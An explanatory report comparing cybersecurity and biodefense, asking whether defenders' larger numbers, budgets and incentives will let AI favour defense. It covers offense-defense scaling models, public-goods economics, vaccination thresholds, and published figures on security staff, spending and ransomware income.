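# Defender numbers, budgets and incentives in cybersecurity versus biodefense

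## What is the argument that defenders' numbers and incentives will make AI favor defense?

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, spy, extort or destroy. Biodefense prevents, detects and responds to biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Artificial intelligence matters to both fields because it can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a weakness in a program is useful to the program's owner and to a thief, and a model with extensive knowledge of biology could help a vaccine designer or someone who wants to start an epidemic.

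Researchers use the term offense-defense balance for how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. The term comes from military studies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe applied it to cybersecurity in 2019, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). The Course Correct, an essay series on the subject, writes the balance as a ratio. If an attack costs three times as much as the defense that stops it, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. The ratio depends on the attacker, target and goal, so neither cybersecurity nor biodefense has a single overall balance.

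One optimistic argument about AI and hacking is that almost everyone who uses a computer wants it to be secure, while the few people who want to break in have less money. If everyone gets similar AI tools, defenders should therefore gain more from them.

### What defenders do

Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an attacker needs both a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker could use) and an exploit (a working method of using it). A defender has to find the vulnerability, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) and install the patch. Often a different party does each step, and the patch protects only the systems where someone has installed it.

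*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's developers have since written a patch, but an attacker can still crash an OpenBSD firewall if its operator has not installed it.

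AI can already do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, but system owners still have to install the patches. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Biodefense involves more stages and more groups of people than cybersecurity. Prevention includes keeping dangerous material away from people who would misuse it, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei noted that no US federal rule required such checks, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Detection depends on biosurveillance, the continuous collection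 and analysis of health, laboratory and environmental data to notice outbreaks. Scientists and companies develop medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The public health workforce, the staff of health agencies and their laboratories, then has to get those products to people during an outbreak.

Two economic concepts explain much of the difference between the fields. One is the public good, which benefits people who did not pay for it and is not used up when they use it, so markets supply too little of it. In software, a repair to FFmpeg, the freely shared code that nearly every major video service relies on, is close to a pure example. In biology, an early warning of an outbreak is another, because it helps people in countries that paid nothing towards the laboratory that issued it.

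An externality is a harm or benefit that someone's action causes for others. For example, a small supplier that neglects its security can give attackers an easy way into its larger customers. Amodei's biological example concerns AI companies. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons, and on some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running them. A competitor that dropped its filter would save money but put everyone else at risk.

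### The five premises

Spelled out, the hopeful argument needs all of these to be true:

1. Owners of computer systems outnumber attackers.
2. Owners can get AI tools at least as good as the attackers' tools, and can spend more on them.
3. Each owner gains from securing its own system.
4. Each owner has the power to change that system.
5. Owners install fixes before attackers use the flaws.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, supplies most of the supporting detail. He collected nine arguments from the literature that cyber defense has the advantage and nine that offense does, and asked how AI would change each. On numbers, he emphasizes sharing. When one defender discovers an attack technique, security companies can automatically pass its signature to all the others. Attackers who trade techniques on hacking forums also reveal them to any defenders who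 read those forums. The market for protection includes nearly everybody, so it supports many competing sellers.

Spending matters most once an intruder is inside a network. The owner can buy as much computing power as it can afford and use it on its own machines. The intruder must either use the victim's computers or send data out to his own, and both can expose him. Lohn observes that an owner can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder could neither scan it nor copy it out without risking detection. The owner loses this advantage with open-source code, which an attacker can download and study on his own computers.

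The premises about incentive and control depend on the defender owning the system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it acknowledges that the figure is hard to estimate. A company that avoids its share of those losses keeps the money, so it has a reason to defend itself that doesn't depend on law or public spirit. It also decides which programs run, which machines connect and who may open what. Lohn compares this control with a land battle, where the defender digs trenches and lays mines, and the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. A network's defender can also rebuild the network itself.

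Defenders also need time. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* describes a "window of vulnerability" that opens when someone discovers an exploit and closes when users have the patch. The developer has to fix the code and publish the new version, and every user has to update, which can take months. Optimists expect AI to shorten this window. A model could also keep it from opening at all by checking code before release. An owner who lacks good tools, a reason to use them, authority over the system or enough time stays exposed, no matter how many other owners there are.

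### Zuckerberg and Anthropic

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made an early version of the case in July 2024, when he defended releasing AI models for anyone to download. According to TIME's summary, he wrote that open-source software had historically been more secure because more people could inspect it. He also argued that companies and governments with a lot of computing power would counter deliberate misuse by using their own AI to police less sophisticated actors, as long as everyone had access to "similar generations of models". If the models are equal, whoever has more computing power gets more out of them.

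This version depends almost entirely on the premise about tools and spending. It assumes that large institutions keep small bad actors in check and that ordinary owners have little to do. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, objected in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Zuckerberg himself was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced.

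Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Zuckerberg signed in August 2026, gives ordinary owners a much larger part. He argues that a person who had the only superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, the same ability would harden and update every system, making them all safer than today. He also repeats the point that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. But he calls the outcome definite only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants AI companies to make engineers available to the government and give it unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can repair critical systems early.

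Anthropic makes a similar forecast but adopts nearly the opposite policy. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing. This is an example of trusted access, in which an AI company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic said it aimed to give defenders a "durable advantage", reasoning that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it good at finding and fixing flaws.

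Carlini and colleagues also compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried, correctly, that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defense. The team expects language models to follow the same path "eventually", with owners fixing bugs before new code ships, but warns that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

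By June, the hope was for a "permanent advantage for defenders", as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put it. The same announcement predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In August the company set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security because, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain widely used code and may lack the staff to defend it. The company thereby concedes that some code owners cannot outspend attackers.

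The two companies disagree about when to release the tools widely. Zuckerberg thinks restricting them leaves a long tail of systems unrepaired. Anthropic thinks defenders need a head start, because a general release would reach attackers before anyone had patched the flaws. Both companies build and distribute these models, so both have a commercial interest in believing that wide use ends well. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, has less at stake and is less optimistic. It sees a way for defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do, provided the tools are reliable and defenders keep pace with faster discovery of flaws, but it calls that outcome "far from guaranteed".

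### Why Amodei treats biology differently

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not extend the company's optimism to biology. His first concern is the number of capable attackers. He argues that few people so far have had both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to kill at random, because people with the training tend to have careers, stable lives and much to lose. An AI model that could coach an untrained person through the work would make the weapon available to people who have the wish but lack the skill. Attackers would still be a tiny minority, but many more of them could be capable of succeeding.

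Amodei then describes an asymmetry between attack and defense: a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extraordinarily quickly, much of the damage happens first. He favors work on early detection, air purification, protective equipment and fast vaccines, and he thinks technology might one day shift the balance toward defense. For now, he expects little from these defenses and would rely mainly on preventing the attack.

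Amodei gives two reasons for spending less of the essay on hacking. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and the offense-defense balance "may be more tractable" in cybersecurity. The first reason concerns how much harm an attack would do, so only the second bears on whether defenders will have the advantage. Even there his claim is modest. He sees "at least some hope" that defense could keep up, if society invests in it properly.

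Zuckerberg also distinguishes biodefense from cybersecurity. In the 2026 essay, he approaches biological risk with "additional humility", since there are few historical precedents, and suggests that attacks have been rare because they bring no financial reward. He relies here on attackers' lack of motive, whereas for software he relied on defenders' strength. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments.

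Defenders' advantage in numbers carries over from cybersecurity to biology, since billions of people want to avoid an epidemic and very few want to cause one. Their access to tools also carries over, because governments, universities and drug companies can obtain AI models as good as a terrorist's and could outspend him if they chose to. Their incentives carry over only in part. A person gains from their own vaccination, and a landlord might gain from cleaner air in an office block, but an agency that spots an outbreak early mostly benefits other people.

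Defenders have less control in biodefense than in cybersecurity. A company can change its own software, but nobody owns the population through which a virus spreads or can send it an update. Vaccination is the nearest equivalent to installing a patch, and it requires a product, trials, factories, clinics and each recipient's consent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and suggests that reform could help biodefense. These requirements slow the response. Vaccines also can't spread the way a virus does, whereas a patch can travel over the same network as a self-spreading computer worm.

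### One flaw against all of them

Skeptics answer the hopeful argument with the old saying that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must close them all. PauseAI, which campaigns against building more powerful AI, repeats it right after conceding that by far most people are on the defending side.

Lohn illustrates the slogan with an example. Suppose a superior defensive AI identifies and blocks a million possible lines of attack, while an inferior offensive AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the offensive AI gets in. This assumes that both sides draw more or less at random from a very large pool. If the defensive AI instead finds every line of attack that the offensive AI finds, it blocks them all.

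Someone who believes the slogan can accept that owners are more numerous and richer than attackers but deny that this makes them safe. Attackers choose whom to strike, so a thousand careful companies do not protect a careless one, and more owners means more targets. The slogan most weakens the premise about timing, because it requires owners to install every important fix before an attacker arrives, where an optimist might have settled for most of them. It does not weaken the premises about incentive and control, and an owner with more flaws to fix has, if anything, more reason to start.

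The usual reply is that one flaw is seldom enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* explains that attackers commonly have to take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice them. One exception was the Heartbleed vulnerability, which let attackers read other users' private information directly, with few further defenses in the way.

Even a defender who has the right fix may hesitate to use it, because a bad update can cause the same kind of damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem with AI tools: defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt them without standard ways to assure their quality, while attackers don't have this concern.

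In biology, the slogan applies to people as well as to flaws. Amodei writes that the motive for mass killing may be extremely rare, but "it only has to materialize once". The reply about detection is also weaker in biology, because a contagious agent may have spread well beyond its first victims by the time doctors notice it.

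## When do more defenders and more money beat attackers?

A ratio such as 3:1 implies that an attacker needs three times the defender's budget whether the two sides spend thousands or billions. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio changes as spending rises, and asked who gains when both sides invest more. AI makes this question practical because a tool that finds flaws more cheaply works like a bigger budget for everyone who has it.

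### Offense first, defense later

Their simplest example is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall achieves little, since an invader can go around the end. Doubling the spending to finish the wall therefore much more than doubles the protection. Cost seems to have been one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line, the fortifications on its eastern border, along the border with Belgium. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed that gap before Germany invaded through it.

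For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days, flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. The system has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. In the model, any flaw that both sides find counts as the defender's. When both budgets are small, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. As the budgets approach N, the defender finds nearly every flaw and the attacker's total falls towards zero.

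The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and effort produces discoveries at a steady rate until none remain. Relaxing them, for example to allow diminishing returns, did not appear to remove the basic pattern. A fourth simplification matters more for the argument about numbers, because the model treats everyone with an interest in patching as one defender with one budget and so cannot show whether a thousand owners do better than one. The model also assumes that this defender acts, but as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, an attacker who invests something beats a company that invests nothing.

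Garfinkel and Dafoe also give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. Fully covering a point must stop any attack there. The defender must be able to cover every point fully at some level of spending. Below that level, the attacker must be able to find a gap. The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time. Ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, even though the ratio of spending is the same. The ship can't prevent this by firing far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

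### An illustration with 100 flaws

If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q, the attacker finds an average of 100q flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − q of those, which leaves the attacker 100q(1 − q) usable flaws. This is the formula above with equal budgets. An AI tool that raises q from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides nearly triples the number of usable flaws, from 9 to 25, but one that raises q to 0.99 cuts it to about 1.

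The example so far assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share f of them in time, the number of usable flaws becomes 100q(1 − fq). The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chance of finding each flaw (q) | All finds fixed (f = 1) | 80% fixed (f = 0.8) | 15% fixed (f = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 84 |

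If the defender fixes 15% of the flaws it finds, better search by both sides always helps the attacker. The number of usable flaws falls only once q exceeds 1/(2f), and since q cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if f is greater than one half. Even then, the defender may end up worse off than it began. At f = 0.8, perfect search by both sides leaves 20 usable flaws, compared with 9 at q = 0.1. For perfect search to leave fewer usable flaws than q = 0.1 does, the defender would have to fix more than 91% of what it finds.

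A richer defender runs into the same limit. Suppose the attacker finds 30 of 100 flaws, and the defender raises its own discovery rate from 30% to 90%. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the flaws the attacker can use drop from 21 to 3. If it fixes only 15% of what it finds, they drop from 29 to 26, and the defender would have done better to spend the money on repairs. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a fuller model, in which attackers can keep gathering around each flaw until someone patches it, and also concludes that discovery and patching capacity are two separate bottlenecks.

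The defender would benefit if both sides found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people, who each work in their own way. In Lohn's case where the defender's AI finds every flaw the attacker's AI finds, 100q(1 − f) flaws stay usable. At f = 0.15 and q = 0.99, that is still 84 flaws, so the overlap barely helps an owner who rarely patches.

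The illustration treats all flaws as equally dangerous and ignores attacks that need several flaws in sequence. It also leaves out time and new code. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, address some of these gaps for the defense of AI systems. They prove that a defender eventually closes off a finite set of attacks if every remaining attack keeps some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo those repairs. But they distinguish eventually blocking each attack from having all of them blocked at the same time. If the set keeps growing, a defender could do the first without ever doing the second.

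The illustration also holds the attacker's behavior fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI both strengthens attacks directly and erodes the target's defenses. The more defense there is to erode, the more the attacker gains from buying better AI. Higher spending by the defender therefore gives the attacker a reason to spend more too, which may erase some of the defender's lead.

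### When there is too much to search

A small simulation that Marcel D described in a 2023 comment on the essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) appears to contradict the optimistic half of this result. Attackers and defenders search a grid of squares, a few of which hide vulnerabilities. If the two sides together can check only 10% of the grid, most flaws go unnoticed, and multiplying both budgets by ten makes someone more likely to find them. On an infinite grid, the extra money helps only the attacker, because the defender almost never checks the same squares. On a grid of one square, it makes no difference, because both sides find whatever is there and all that matters is who finds it first.

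The result for large grids matches the rising half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If N grows without limit in their formula while the budgets stay fixed, the share that the defender misses approaches 1 and the attacker keeps everything it finds. The two models disagree only about small grids, where Marcel D has the attacker and defender race and Garfinkel and Dafoe award every tie to the defender. Marcel D warned that the program had only been spot-checked and might contain bugs, but the result for large grids also follows from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula.

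The outcome therefore depends on whether defenders can ever search most of the attack surface. Lohn thinks the supply of flaws is probably finite, but notes that people have so far found them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. AI could make the search harder by writing more code that needs defending, or easier by writing code with fewer flaws. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best tools across their whole attack surface, while attackers need to pay to use them on only one part. Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for a decisive defensive advantage is that defenders find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

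Tabarrok doubts that any of this shifts the balance between attackers and defenders much. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won a decisive advantage. That is a fair reason to distrust predictions of sudden collapse, but it is weak evidence about scaling, because his essay doesn't measure the cost of attacks or of preventing them. One commenter added that the public knows too little about offensive operations to judge the balance. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend themselves, so a technology that favors attack or defense both helps and hurts everyone. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that this doesn't describe someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon.

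### Why head counts mislead

If 1,000 separate owners replace the single defender, and each is 99% likely to be secure independently of the others, the chance that all of them are secure is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. At least one is almost certainly insecure, and on average ten are. To cut the chance of having any insecure owner to 1%, each owner would have to be 99.999% likely to be secure.

The effect of adding defenders depends on what the attacker wants. Lohn gives the example of soldiers who need to open the door locks of one particular building. If each owner has a 1% chance of being breached, the soldiers' chance of success is 1%, however many other owners there are. A ransomware gang that will target anyone able to pay is almost certain to find a victim among 1,000 such owners, and adding another thousand gives it about ten more victims.

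The gang also has to find owners who are open to attack, and do so cheaply. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers for this, because attackers already accept repeated failure, and when attempts are cheap, a few successes pay for the rest. If an attempt costs $1 and a success earns $5,000, one success in 5,000 attempts covers the cost.

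Having more defenders helps when one person's work serves everyone. A volunteer who fixes a shared software library writes the patch once, however many organizations use it. But each organization then has to test and install the patch, and the first to do so saves the others little work. An AI tool that could install the patch safely would therefore save far more work than one that writes it, because thousands of organizations may need to install the same patch.

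Sharing code also changes how failures are distributed. If all 1,000 owners ran the same product in the same way, there would be a 1% chance that all of them were open and a 99% chance that none were. The average number of open owners is ten either way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes financial institutions whose AI agents run on the same underlying model. If the gain from an attack grows with the number of users while its cost stays the same, the shared system becomes a better target as more institutions adopt it. In the paper's model, institutions also spend too little on prevention because trouble at one can spread to others.

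### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists often assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can instead be the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and explained it with city walls. Protection depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from everyone's combined labor, on the weakest link if the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

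In Varian's model, participant i gains a value vᵢ if the system holds and bears a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort. The chance that the system holds rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the last. Each participant stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth to them. Suppose three participants, each acting alone, would stop at 2, 5 and 9 units.

- **Total effort:** the keenest owner supplies 9 units. The other two already have more protection than they would have paid for, so they supply nothing.
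- **Best shot:** the keenest owner again supplies 9 and the others free-ride.
- **Weakest link:** all three supply 2 units. Doing more than the least willing owner is a waste, so that owner sets the level for everybody.

The keenest owner's 9 units are still too few for the group, because that owner ignores what the protection is worth to the other two. In the weakest-link case, it may also happen that nobody starts, because an owner who expects the others to do nothing has no reason to act. Otherwise, a weakest-link good gives people little room to free-ride, since anyone who shirks loses the protection too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people making real choices. As theory predicted, participants free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

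Varian also found that when the work is easier for some participants than for others, group size affects reliability. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy, which makes total-effort systems more reliable, and someone who finds it very hard, which makes weakest-link systems less reliable. In software, searching a large body of shared code is mostly total effort, while finding one particular flaw in it is a best shot. Protecting a network that an intruder can enter through any member is a weakest-link task. Adding defenders therefore improves the search but makes the network harder to secure.

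The remedies differ as well. When security depends on total effort, Varian would fine the party who can reduce the risk most cheaply, by the amount that a failure costs everyone else. That generally does not work when security depends on the weakest link, because everyone has to do their part. In that case, he would have courts set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage.

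### What a firm will rationally spend

A defender with more money than the attacker won't necessarily spend it. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. The firm's expected loss is the chance of a breach without further spending, multiplied by the loss the breach would cause. For two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, they found that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of that expected loss.

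The 1/e bound can be derived for one of those families, in which spending z reduces the risk to v·e^(−kz), so each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The firm maximizes vL(1 − e^(−kz)) − z by spending z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(m)/m, where m = kvL, and its maximum is 1/e, at m = e. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the bound isn't universal by constructing a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the firm should spend up to 50% of the expected loss.

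The firm also counts only its own losses. Suppose a breach has an expected cost of $1 million to the firm and $3 million to its customers and suppliers. If k is set to put the firm at the bound, it spends $368,000 and leaves 37% of the original risk. Someone who counted the whole $4 million would spend about $878,000 and leave 9%. Both decisions are rational, and neither depends on how much cash the firm has.

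Varian adds an attacker to the same kind of calculation. The chance that the system holds then depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what the defender stands to lose, than it costs the attacker relative to the prize, the defender makes just enough effort and the attacker gives up. If effort costs the defender relatively more, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A large company guarding its main product might well be in the better position. A volunteer who maintains code that banks rely on has little of their own at stake, while the attacker's prize is access to the banks.

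### The same cases in biodefense

Vaccine discovery looks like a best-shot problem, because one good design can protect people everywhere and a second vaccine against the same disease adds much less. The model predicts that the country or company with the most to gain relative to its costs will pay and the others will wait, even though a vaccine is usually worth far more to society than to its maker. It also predicts that defenders need good AI tools in only one capable laboratory.

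The "best shot" label fits a finished vaccine design better than the search for one. If each candidate vaccine has an independent 20% chance of working, five candidates have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, so extra teams are useful until one succeeds. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls goods like this "better shot" and treats Hirshleifer's best shot as the extreme case. Manufacturing, by contrast, is total effort, because every factory adds to the supply of doses.

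A vaccine is also a best shot against only one disease or a few related ones. Chris Said, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, observed that if bad actors could easily create hundreds of viruses, defenders might need hundreds of vaccines. People would not want to take them all, and immunology limits how broadly any one vaccine can work. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders could not cover every point, so more investment on both sides might keep favoring the attacker. Measures that work against many pathogens, such as cleaning the air with ultraviolet light, come closer to full coverage, though Said worried about side effects from using the light everywhere.

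Outbreak detection across countries is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a disease that starts where nobody is testing can spread abroad before anyone notices. The weakest country matters more when an attacker chooses where the outbreak starts. If nine out of ten countries would each detect an outbreak within a week 90% of the time, and the tenth would do so 20% of the time, a natural outbreak that is equally likely to start in any of them has an 83% chance of being detected within a week. An attacker who picks the weakest country cuts that chance to 20%.

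If a country with weak laboratories misses an outbreak, a country with good ones can still detect the disease in arriving travelers. That would be later than a local laboratory would have caught it, but perhaps still in time to help. Strong countries can therefore partly make up for weak ones, which makes detection a "weaker-link" good. A rich country that already detects outbreaks well may gain more by paying for a laboratory in the weakest country than by adding another of its own. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable international institutions can get countries to cooperate more on goods of this type than they would on their own.

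Vaccination is a total-effort problem with a threshold. If one infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. That threshold is two-thirds for R = 3 and 93% for R = 15. If R = 3 and the vaccine makes 90% of recipients immune, a country has to vaccinate about 74% of its people.

Here, large numbers help the defender, unlike in the case of computer owners. Among 1,000 people who are each 99% likely to be immune, about ten are susceptible, just as about ten of the 1,000 owners were open to attack. But a virus can reach those ten people only through chance contacts, whereas a hacker can pick out the vulnerable owners. With R = 3, each case therefore infects only 0.03 other people on average, and the outbreak dies out.

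That calculation assumes that people mix evenly. If the ten susceptible people all attend the same school, the disease can still spread among them, and a country above the threshold overall can have outbreaks in communities below it. Protection in those places depends on the least vaccinated group rather than on the national total. There is also no threshold if the vaccine prevents illness without stopping transmission, and each dose then mainly benefits the person who takes it.

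Free riding on vaccination is milder than Varian's total-effort case predicts, because people who get vaccinated protect themselves as well as others. Free riding gets worse as more people get vaccinated, because the last people needed to reach the threshold face the least risk of infection and so have the least reason to get vaccinated. In a new epidemic, vaccination also has to be fast. If most of a country's people catch the disease before coverage reaches two-thirds, the vaccine comes too late for them, however many were willing to take it.

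## How many people and how much money does each side have?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula takes each side's effort as given. In practice, defenders publish a good deal about their staff and budgets, but nobody counts hackers or people who want to start an epidemic. The defenders' totals also need careful interpretation, because most security spending protects ordinary business against ordinary crime, and most public health workers work on things like restaurant inspections, tuberculosis and childhood vaccines.

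### The security workforce

The usual estimate of the number of cyber defenders worldwide is 5.5 million. It comes from *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), an early release from the yearly survey by ISC2, an association of certified security professionals. The workforce had grown by 0.1% since 2023, after growing 8.7% the year before, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*. The estimate is based on a survey of 15,852 practitioners and decision-makers.

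Many of the 5.5 million probably do other work as well. *Closing the cybersecurity workforce gap* (Security Magazine, 2021) reports that ISC2's 2021 study surveyed people who spent at least 25% of their time on security. If the 2024 figure uses the same threshold, the 5.5 million do the work of between 1.4 million and 5.5 million full-time staff. The lower number assumes that everyone spends exactly 25% of their time on security. Official statistics are much narrower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in the United States in 2024, but that is a single job title and excludes, for example, network engineers who maintain firewalls.

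ISC2 also used to publish a "workforce gap", the difference between the number of staff employers had and the number they needed, based partly on respondents' opinions. In 2024 the gap was about 4.8 million, so filling it would have nearly doubled the workforce. The 2025 study, which had 16,029 participants, moved away from head counts, and ISC2 (2025) now considers skills more critical than adding people. In that study, 88% of respondents said a skills shortage had caused at least one significant security consequence at their organization in the past year. Only a third said their organization treated security as a critical business function.

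Even at the largest organizations, 46% of respondents reported budget cuts and 32% reported layoffs. In the United States, employers posted 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025, according to CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). The count doesn't show why postings fell or whether employment fell too. Possible causes include tight budgets, fewer people changing jobs and AI doing some of the work.

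### What defenders spend on security

Spending has kept growing while the workforce stalled. Gartner (2025), a market research company, put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and projected $213 billion for 2025. Its forecast for 2026 rose from $240 billion to $244 billion in the September 2025 update by Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*. The newest edition, summarized by Software Strategies Blog, raises it to $247.5 billion. The September update's projection is $322 billion by 2029.

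These are purchases of security products and services, so they leave out most of what companies pay their own security staff. That omission could be large. Using invented but plausible numbers, three million in-house staff costing $50,000 each would add $150 billion to the total.

However, much of this money has little to do with the contest over software flaws. It pays for spam filters, login systems, backup services and proof for auditors that the company follows the rules. A retailer that doubles its spending on login checks improves its defenses without finding or repairing any flaws in its code.

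### What attackers earn, and how many there are

The best figures on attackers' income come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis tracked about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Its 2024 figure grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. So the gangs' income was roughly flat, although the number of attacks they claimed rose by 50%. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, but the gangs partly made up for this by going after larger victims, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

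Thieves took considerably more by stealing cryptocurrency directly. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate of more than $3.4 billion for 2025, with about 59% going to North Korea. Adding ransomware brings the total to at least $4.2 billion. The real total is higher, because tracing companies report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). The $4.2 billion also leaves out stolen trade secrets, bank fraud and espionage, which don't appear as payments on a public ledger.

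Attackers' costs can be tiny compared with their income. Some hackers specialize in breaking into companies and selling the access to others. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these sellers in 2025, and ransomware gangs took in nearly $60 for every dollar of that. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, so $14 million would buy access to about 10,000 victims at the 2023 price and about 32,000 at the 2026 price. Darkweb IQ, which collected the prices, attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that is often hard to use.

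The damage from an attack can far exceed what the attacker earns. One ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all ransomware gangs combined are known to have collected that year. Comparing defenders' budgets with attackers' income is therefore a poor guide to how much defenders stand to lose.

The number of attackers is much less certain than their income. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 2,122 victims whom gangs named online in the first quarter of 2026. The ten largest groups accounted for 71% of them, and the largest, Qilin, for 338. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranked the once-dominant LockBit 35th, so at least 35 groups were active that year. But groups vary in size. When British police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found 194 affiliates, the freelancers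 who carry out attacks with a gang's software and share the proceeds. Some affiliates work with several gangs, so adding up each group's members would count them more than once.

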